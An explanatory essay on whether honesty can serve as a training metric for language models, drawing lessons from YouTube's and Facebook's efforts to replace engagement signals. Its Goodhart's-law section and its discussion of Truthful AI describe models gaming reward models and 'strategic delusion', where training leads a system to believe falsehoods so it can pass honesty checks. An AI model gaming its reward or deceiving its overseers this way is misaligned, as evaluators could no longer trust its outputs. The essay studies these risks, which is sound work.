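# Can honesty be a training metric for language models? Lessons from recommender systems' attempts to replace engagement

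## Background: proxies, training signals and what honesty means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, products or other items that each user of a platform sees. A language model is a program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer people. Developers shape both kinds of system by optimization, in which they pick a number and a training procedure adjusts the system until the number rises. The number is almost never the target, the thing developers want, which may be that people find their time on the platform well spent or that a chatbot answers honestly. It is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target such as a click or a paid rater's verdict.

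Platforms first trained recommender systems on clicks, and some then turned to viewing time. For over a decade, engineers have tried to correct those signals with satisfaction surveys, quality scores and measures of well-being. Developers of language models now have a similar problem with honesty, which users want but server logs don't record. The question is whether honesty can be turned into a metric that still measures honesty after models are trained to increase it. The longer history of recommender systems is relevant because both kinds of system work in a similar way. A model predicts what people would respond to or approve of, and the system then delivers more of whatever scores well.

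### How a recommender ranks

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps in a recommender system. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a final step reorders the list so that, for instance, one topic does not fill the screen. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the published code of X (formerly Twitter) backwards from the finished feed, puts the candidate pool at about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the "For You" page.

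To score a candidate, the system usually predicts how likely each of several responses is (a click, a like, a reply), multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. Engineers call this sum the value function.

A recommender might rank two items by the predicted probabilities of a click and of a "yes" to a survey question about satisfaction. Item A has a click probability of 0.30 and a satisfaction probability of 0.20. Item B has 0.20 and 0.60. On clicks alone, A comes first. With satisfaction added at a weight of 0.5, A scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 and B scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50, so B comes first. The order changes only when the weight exceeds 0.25, so adding satisfaction at a lower weight has no effect on how this pair is ranked.

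The platform predicts how likely each reaction is, but the weight it gives a reaction is its own judgment of what that reaction is worth, as Li and Gao (2026) explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* In 2023 X's formula gave 13.5 points for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like; the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. The trade outlet Social Media Today lists other weights from that release, including 20 points when a user copies a post's link and −234 when a user reports the post. With those weights, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234 points, nearly half of what a certain like would add. Outsiders seldom see such figures. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depended on models, lists or settings that the company had left out, and the components that filter and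 rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

In a weighted sum, one signal can also substitute for another. An item C with a click probability of 0.60 and a satisfaction probability of 0.05 would score 0.625 and beat both A and B, though almost nobody who sees it is satisfied. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and compared scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources and sometimes increased it. A rule that withheld a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage substantially. This result comes from a simulation and treats replies as a sign of thought, which may be wrong because people also reply in anger. The substitution problem doesn't depend on the simulation, because it follows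 from adding the signals together. If honesty is one term in a sum, a charming enough answer can score well without being honest.

### Why platforms could train on engagement

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behavior that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or another party. By that definition, engagement was a proxy from the start. A platform can log it within seconds for every item it shows, at no extra cost. An advertising business also earns more when people stay longer, though Stray and colleagues point out that in many settings better-optimized content does not translate directly into revenue. A subscription service's revenue depends on whether people keep paying. The two other sources of labels they describe, survey answers and the judgments of paid annotators, are scarcer because only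 a very small fraction of users ever see a survey and every annotation costs money.

Engagement ranking also delivered what companies hoped for. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public summary of the evidence. It came out of a daylong workshop where 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions tried to agree on what the industry had learned. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, meaning that users keep coming back. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts per day. These comparisons overstate the effect of engagement alone, since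 the normal feeds also used many other ranking terms. Even so, anyone proposing a different signal had to compete with one that visibly worked for the company.

### Four levels at which a metric can steer

"The platform maximizes watch time" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
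|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Long-run holdout comparison | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes helped, judged against users who did not receive them | Difference in daily active users, views, quality |
| Launch decision | Whether one change goes live, after a test of one to two weeks | Difference in clicks, views, quality |
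| Ranking weight | Which item a user sees first | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A metric can be used at one level and not at others, and the pressure on it depends on the level. A ranking weight affects every item in every feed, while a number that managers read twice a year affects the product only through their decisions. The levels can also give opposite answers about the same change. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, chiefly the penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry ads. After a month these users were more active, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test would have supported removing the quality terms, even though the long holdout supported keeping them.

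Language-model development has the same levels under other names. A company may announce honesty as a goal, test for it before a release, or include it in the score used to train the model. Honesty is a training metric in the strict sense only in the third case.

### How language models learn from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the web. This does not make it answer questions helpfully or truthfully, since much of that text does neither. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the method on which most later ones are based. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

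The recipe has three steps. First, people wrote about 13,000 good answers to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Next, 40 contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model on about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with high scores. This kind of training, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, is called reinforcement learning.

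Why ask for comparisons and not for marks out of ten? People hand out marks inconsistently, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The reward model then spares them from judging every output. In the standard version it assigns each answer *y* a number *r*(*y*), and takes the probability that a rater prefers *y* to a rival *y′* to be

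1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. A high score therefore means that raters would probably pick the answer over its rivals, but the answer may still be false.

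Measured by human preference, the method worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The answers also became more truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Preference and truthfulness can evidently rise together, at least from a low starting point. But Ouyang and colleagues were clear that they had optimized for the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", which is why developers add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started.

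Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the result with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) scores the answer against it, so training depends heavily on the quality of the judge. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision where no checker exists. Honesty is hard to fit into this scheme because a checker can compare a statement with the correct answer, but not with what the model believed when it made the statement.

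The analogy with recommenders is also limited, because a recommender picks from posts that other people wrote, and those people need time to learn what it rewards. Reinforcement learning directly changes the model that writes the text, so within a single training run the model can start to produce text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the phrase covers.

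The mildest kind is regressional. A proxy equals the target plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is rarely the best. If target and noise follow bell curves of equal width, candidates who score four points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, two points above the mean on the target. Selection still helps, but the gain on the target is smaller than the gain on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

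Extremal failures occur when optimization moves a system outside the range of the collected data, where the relationship between proxy and target held. For example, a wind gauge may be reliable in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so someone who trusts it in a hurricane will underestimate the damage.

In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without changing the target. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case in reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

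Adversarial failures require a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. On a platform, the second party is anyone who studies the ranking in order to rank higher. In training, it could be the model itself. The 2022 paper on reward models left this case out because models at the time were not powerful enough for such strategies, and it warned that its results might no longer hold once models were.

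El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further stops improving the target, from a strong form, in which it makes the target worse. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the gap between measure and target, that is, on how common very large errors are. Long tails favor the strong form. This suggests that an honesty grader's average error rate is the wrong way to judge how safe it is to optimize against. A grader that is slightly off everywhere may be safer than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives top marks to a polished lie.

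### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and deception

Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy overlap in ordinary speech, and a measure of one can be mistaken for a measure of another. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, defines three properties. A system is honest if it believes everything it states, truthful if everything it states is true, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. Accuracy measures truthfulness by degree, as the share of statements or answers that are true.

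Honesty, accuracy and avoiding deception are different things. If a traveler asks about the last train, a railway clerk who remembers last year's timetable might say 23:10 when the train left at 22:40. He is honest but inaccurate. A clerk who believes the last train goes at 22:40 and says 23:10 to strand the traveler is dishonest, even if the timetable changed that morning and 23:10 is right. A third clerk knows that tonight's train is not running and answers, "It has left on time every night this week." He believes what he says and it is true, but he is still deceiving the traveler. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, whether by false statements or by misleading true ones. A clerk can also say something he does not believe without deceiving anyone, for example by reading out an official notice he thinks is nonsense with a wink that the traveler understands.

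Calibration is the match, over many statements, between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who gives 70% to a hundred events, of which seventy happen, is well calibrated. Calibration differs from accuracy. Someone who calls coin tosses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time, while a doctor who is right in 95 cases out of 100 but always says "perhaps 60%" is accurate but badly calibrated. Calibration does not imply honesty either. A bookmaker who knows which matches are fixed could still give every home team a 45% chance, the rate at which home teams usually win. The bookmaker's figures would match the results over a season, but the bookmaker would be hiding which matches were fixed.

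So a test of honesty needs the statement, its meaning in context, and what the speaker believed. Investigators infer a person's beliefs from motives, records and contradictions, but it is disputed whether language models have beliefs to infer. Evans and colleagues found it unclear which beliefs, if any, could be ascribed to 2021 systems such as GPT-3, but expected talk of beliefs to become useful for more sophisticated ones. They take no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs, but suggest two criteria for a good method. The beliefs it ascribes should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that produce the behavior. A method can meet one criterion without the other. A researcher who requires only the first can work from the model's answers, for example by asking the same question in many ways, but testing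 the second requires looking inside the model. Both approaches measure belief by proxy, so a reward for honesty based on either will inherit its errors.

### The case for truthfulness instead

Evans and colleagues conclude that a public standard should rest on truthfulness, and their reasons apply to training as well. Evaluators can check statements against the world without a theory of machine belief. An honesty standard would be easy to evade, because a developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one so opaque that nobody can say what it believes. Responsibility for a falsehood may also be hard to assign in large systems, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. Their most troubling argument is that training could produce what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for passing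 an honesty check and for stating some useful falsehood, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since pressure meant to make statements match beliefs has changed the beliefs instead.

Because no system can be right about everything, *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the day could feasibly have known this. It also warns that reinforcement learning on clicks, a signal recommender systems use, could produce falsehoods optimized for effect, perhaps without the developers' knowledge.

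The truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues propose has drawbacks, some of which they acknowledge. Some institution has to decide what is true, and political interests could capture it or entrench its errors. Truth also becomes harder to judge as systems come to know more than the people who check them. This second problem seems to be the strongest reason to keep working on honesty, because a truthfulness label requires knowing the right answer, while a reliable honesty label, if anyone could produce one, would not. It would be most useful where graders don't know the answer. A system can meet either standard by saying nothing, as Evans and colleagues note in passing. Any reward for truthfulness or honesty must therefore also reward useful answers, and the designer again has to choose how to weight usefulness against the chosen standard.

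### Four questions for every case

Every attempt to replace a proxy, on a video platform or in a chatbot, raises the same questions, including where the labels come from and how much of the traffic they cover. Clicks come from user behavior, and satisfaction scores come from the users who respond. A label for honesty may come from a paid rater, a judge model or a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and each of these makes different kinds of errors. Where labels are sparse, a model has to predict the missing ones, and the system then optimizes the prediction.

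A measure's correlation with what it is meant to track is weak evidence of how well it will work once a system is optimized for it, for all the reasons that Manheim and Garrabrant list, so results from before and after optimization need to be weighed separately. It also matters who decided whether to keep the measure. Stray and colleagues observe that the people who define a recommender's metrics have considerable influence over what it does. A company can drop a measure that works because it lowers another number the company cares about more.

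## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to predicted satisfaction

YouTube has changed the main signal behind its recommendations twice. It moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, and a few years later it added viewers' ratings of what they had watched. Nearly all the public figures on these changes come from YouTube or its owner, Google, and the companies chose what to release.

### Clicks and watch time

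When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, the site showed everyone the same popular videos on one "Trending" page. YouTube then introduced personalized suggestions and measured their success by views. A view began with a click, so the system rewarded titles and thumbnails that attracted clicks. In a 2021 post on the system's history, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match, finds someone in a bedroom talking about it, and goes through several more like it before reaching the real footage. This frustrating search scores higher than finding the right video at once because it produces more clicks.

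In September 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who had joined YouTube that year, wrote to its leaders that the goal should be more watch time, other things being equal. YouTube launched the change in March 2012, after six months of argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog essay that retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. The new system favored suggestions that would lengthen the whole visit. YouTube applied the change first to suggested videos and then to search results. It told creators at the time that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing also earned its partners more revenue.

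Views immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose. The rise shows that the optimization worked, but it is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because watch time was what the system was now built to increase. Retention would be better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's 2021 post when they list the switch to watch time as a case in which clicks fell and retention later rose, but the post gives no retention figure.

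Within months, some creators responded by shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither trick would reliably work, because it judged videos by their contribution to the whole viewing session.

Later in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. The site reached it in October 2016. Goodrow (2017) presented the milestone in *You know what's cool?* as a sign of how much people enjoyed the videos. Watch time was by then both a ranking signal and a company goal, so a change that added hours viewers later regretted would have looked like a success for both purposes.

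### Asking viewers what the time was worth

Watch time counts an hour that viewers regret the same as one they value. YouTube's 2021 post gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman said YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In the survey, viewers rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and the time they spent on it counts as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

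Suppose viewers watch each of two videos for ten minutes, and 80% of them rate the first four or five stars, but only 30% rate the second that highly. The videos have equal watch time, but the first has eight minutes of valued watch time per viewer and the second has three.

However, people rate generously, and platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. If almost everyone picks one of the top two marks, the ratings don't distinguish a tolerable video from an excellent one. One YouTube survey from about 2018 therefore offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". The four positive options spread out answers that would otherwise cluster at the top. The wording also affects what the system treats as satisfaction, since a viewer who thinks a video was just good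 now picks the second-lowest answer.

Most viewers never answer satisfaction surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's. Engineers test the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) aims to correct this bias. Such predictions are rough. One platform, which Cunningham and colleagues do not name, reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve ranking on average over billions of decisions, provided their errors do not consistently favor one kind of video.

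### Several predictions, one score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube factored satisfaction into its ranking of the videos it suggests beside the one now playing. For each candidate video, a neural network uses information about the video, the viewer and the context, such as the device and the time of day, to predict engagement and satisfaction. Engagement includes whether the viewer will click and how long they will watch. Satisfaction includes whether they will press "like" or dismiss the suggestion, and what rating they would give. The network estimates a probability for each yes-or-no outcome and a value for watch time and ratings.

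All these predictions come from one network, but what helps to predict a click may get in the way of predicting a rating. Zhao and colleagues therefore built in several subnetworks, called experts, and let each prediction task combine them in its own proportions. For task *k* the combination is

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *g*ₖ₁(*x*)·*e*₁(*x*) + … + *g*ₖₙ(*x*)·*e*ₙ(*x*),

where *x* describes the candidate and its context, *e*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*, and the proportions *g* add up to one. In practice the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a few of the experts. A small side network also estimates how much of a click is due to a video's place near the top of the list, and the system leaves that part out when it ranks.

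The system combines the predictions by weighted multiplication. Engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues don't publish the weights or the exact formula, but a common form raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results. Multiplying can reduce the substitution problem that comes with adding signals. Items A, B and C from the earlier example have click probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60 and satisfaction probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.05. Multiplied together, these give 0.06, 0.12 and 0.03, so C, which ranked first under addition, comes last. If satisfaction is raised only to the power 0.1, however, C scores 0.44 against 0.26 for A and 0.19 for B, and ranks first again. A developer who multiplies an honesty score into a chatbot's reward would also have to choose its weight, and too small a weight would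 leave users unprotected.

In live tests, a network with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the new one raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in satisfaction came from size. All the versions already predicted satisfaction, so the experiment does not measure what YouTube gained by adding satisfaction to the ranking. Zhao and colleagues also warn that results on stored data often failed to match results with live users. A model that predicts held-back survey answers well may therefore still perform poorly when it ranks videos.

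### The demotion of tabloid-style videos

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and lowered their ranking scores. After three weeks, watch time had fallen 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take this account from Goodrow, as quoted in Doerr's book. YouTube's 2021 post gives only the later result, that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting the videos.

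A typical launch test of one to two weeks would probably have ended while watch time was still down, and a team judged on watch time would have dropped the demotion. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it removed quality terms from its ranking. One plausible explanation is that people click on a lurid video as soon as they see it, but take weeks to decide that a site is no longer worth visiting. If so, short tests are biased against any change whose benefits depend on trust. Similarly, a chatbot that admits it doesn't know something may lose a side-by-side comparison but keep its users for longer, and a rater who compares two answers can't observe whether users stay.

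YouTube still judged the demotion by watch time. If watch time had settled 0.5% lower, the same test would have counted against the change even if viewers had been happier. The case is good evidence for running longer tests, but it doesn't show what a company would do when using a better measure permanently reduces engagement.

### Harms that satisfied viewers do not report

Bergen and Shaw found critics inside and outside the company who said watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The trade outlet MediaPost, citing Bloomberg's reporting, gives the example of a video with over seven million views that claimed every cancer could be cured in weeks. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that after she watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies in 2016, YouTube began playing white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial for her. The blog essay on YouTube's goals collects similar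 stories from young men drawn to the far right. It also quotes a Bloomberg report about an employee who grouped "alt-right" videos into their own category in early 2018 and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming.

This evidence shows that such videos were popular and that YouTube sometimes recommended them, but not how much the recommendations increased viewing. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* points out that measuring this would require knowing what people would have watched without recommendations, since someone who watches extreme videos may have gone looking for them.

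In its 2021 post, YouTube answers the critics by arguing that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-earth videos, even though far more of them are uploaded. It adds that, in surveys, only a very small portion of viewers are satisfied by "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules. It also cites independent papers which concluded that viewing of political videos mostly reflects people's own preferences. But averages like these are weak evidence about the minority of viewers the critics worried about. YouTube also reports that US watch time on borderline videos it recommended to non-subscribers fell by 70% after it began demoting such videos in 2019. A drop that large suggests that the earlier ranking had been producing many of those hours, whether or not it changed anyone's opinions.

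Satisfaction surveys could not solve this problem, because a false video may still delight a viewer. YouTube concedes that this happens with flat-earth videos. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can also push scores down. In December 2018, many viewers clicked dislike on YouTube's year-in-review video to protest the company's policies for creators.

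YouTube therefore built a separate measure. Human evaluators follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is authoritative, and whether it is inaccurate, misleading or harmful. A model trained to predict their judgments then scores every video. YouTube promotes news videos that score high for authority and demotes borderline videos, even when viewers like them. This is probably the most useful precedent for honesty in chatbots. Asking viewers how satisfied they were could not show YouTube whether they had been misled, so it had to pay other people to check the content.

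YouTube found it harder to measure all of this with a single number. In 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that a new internal metric, "quality watch time", already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators, while the company was still deciding how to define it.

### Satisfaction as the main reward

On its current help page for creators, YouTube lists two goals for its algorithm: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and "long-term viewer satisfaction." The page also lists survey responses alongside likes, shares, comments and viewing history. In 2025 the trade outlet Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Neither source shows how much satisfaction counts, but two papers by Google researchers are more specific.

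Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced YouTube's tuned formula with a model whose main reward is satisfaction with the videos people watch. They assume that a viewer goes down a list and at each video either clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. The score of a video is

*p*(click) / (*p*(click) + *p*(leave)) × (*R*(click) − *R*(leave)),

where *R* is the reward that the model expects from the viewer's later activity after each choice. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves one list may find something better elsewhere on YouTube. When the researchers set *R*(leave) to zero, the satisfaction credited to that page's own suggestions rose by 0.2%, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team judged only on its own page would have chosen the worse system.

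The first version of the new model beat the old formula by 0.21% on a long-term satisfaction metric, and the fuller treatment of clicking and leaving added 0.66%. That metric is closely related to the reward, so the gains show that the system produces more of what it is trained to produce. An independent check on viewers would be stronger evidence.

Familiarity can also skew the ratings themselves. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to rate familiar things higher, so a model trained on ratings predicts higher scores for familiar videos and the recommender shows more of them. The paper's correction divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the viewer. Suppose the model predicts 4.4 for a video from a favorite channel, where the average is 4.5, and 4.0 for one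 from an unknown channel, where the average is 3.6. The corrected scores are 0.98 and 1.11, so the unfamiliar video ranks higher.

YouTube has launched this correction. Ren and colleagues report that the share of watch time going to content new to the viewer rose by 0.83 percentage points, while total watch time and short-term satisfaction held steady. The confidence intervals they print for their method do not contain the corresponding estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The method also treats the whole advantage of familiar videos as bias. Some of that advantage is surely real, since people go back to channels they like, but YouTube cannot determine how much from the ratings alone.

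## Facebook: meaningful social interactions

YouTube corrected its engagement signals by asking viewers what they thought of a video. In January 2018 Facebook instead changed how it weighted users' actions, giving the most weight to those that seemed to show people connecting with each other. It called the resulting metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know about MSI mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Many are memos by employees who wanted something changed, so they cover problems better than successes.

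### The aim and the research behind it

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favor posts people might discuss with their friends and show less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting, which he said does not produce a meaningful interaction.

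A month earlier, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the scientific case in *Hard Questions*. They argued that passive scrolling tends to make people feel worse and that active exchange with friends tends to help. In one experiment, University of Michigan students assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood that evening than students assigned to post or talk to friends. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, especially when they were in touch with close friends. The second result is a correlation, and people who feel better may simply write more. Most later survey studies have not found that active use reliably helps or that passive use reliably harms.

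Ginsberg and Burke also found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health than average, and that the benefits of using Facebook came from one-to-one exchanges, not from broadcasting status updates. Both findings should have worried anyone about to build a metric from likes and comments.

Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, from internal memos obtained for The Wall Street Journal, that employees feared users might eventually leave. More comments would therefore count as a business success even if users felt no better.

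### How the metric worked

Facebook built the first version of the metric in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the team chose the weights. The team asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. It also studied experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each action kept people posting, rather than how much it meant to them.

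| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5 or 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

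Facebook ranked posts by using these points as the weights in its value function and adjusting the total for the user's closeness to the poster, according to a reconstruction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The formula gives a long comment 30 points whether it is an insult or a message of condolence. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. The photo scores 0.30 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.60. If the user has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's provocative post, a 5% chance of reacting with an emoji and a 6% chance of writing a long comment, that post scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.06 = 2.10. The multiplier of 0.3 for strangers reduces this to 0.63, which still ranks the post above the photo.

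### Small effects on satisfaction, none on well-being

The change helped the business for a while. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note that says MSI increased both revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts may use different measures of time. In India, however, staff found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

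The effects on how people felt were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues collected the leaked results. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, or from 1,000 to 1,005 if the increase was relative. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the recent MSI changes with a group that had gone without them for six months, and it found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was likely tiny. However, surveys of general well-being rarely detect effects from ranking changes of any kind, so this result is only weak evidence against MSI.

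A more damaging null result came from a question Facebook also asked, about whether the feed showed people who were important to the user. This was close to the stated purpose of the change, yet even in large samples the change's effect on the answers was at most barely significant. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. One memo recorded that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the heavy weights on comments and reshares more than offset this benefit.

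### A correction built from engagement

MSI failed partly because Facebook built it from engagement, the same behavior it was meant to correct. The data company Surge AI describes the metric on its blog as essentially engagement from friends and family. It counted a comment the same way whether the comment showed that two people cared about each other or that one of them was furious.

From 2017, Facebook's ranking system counted every reaction emoji, including "angry", as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed a stronger response. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but doing so made the system more likely to show them similar posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political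 misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Weekly figures from a 2020 document support that ratio: 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. But they were concentrated on the posts that Facebook least wanted to spread, so they could still have had a large effect on those posts.

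Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while activity on the site did not change. This is the strongest evidence that the formula itself was at fault. Employees had proposed similar changes since 2019. Metz quotes a planning document from July 2020 in which staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

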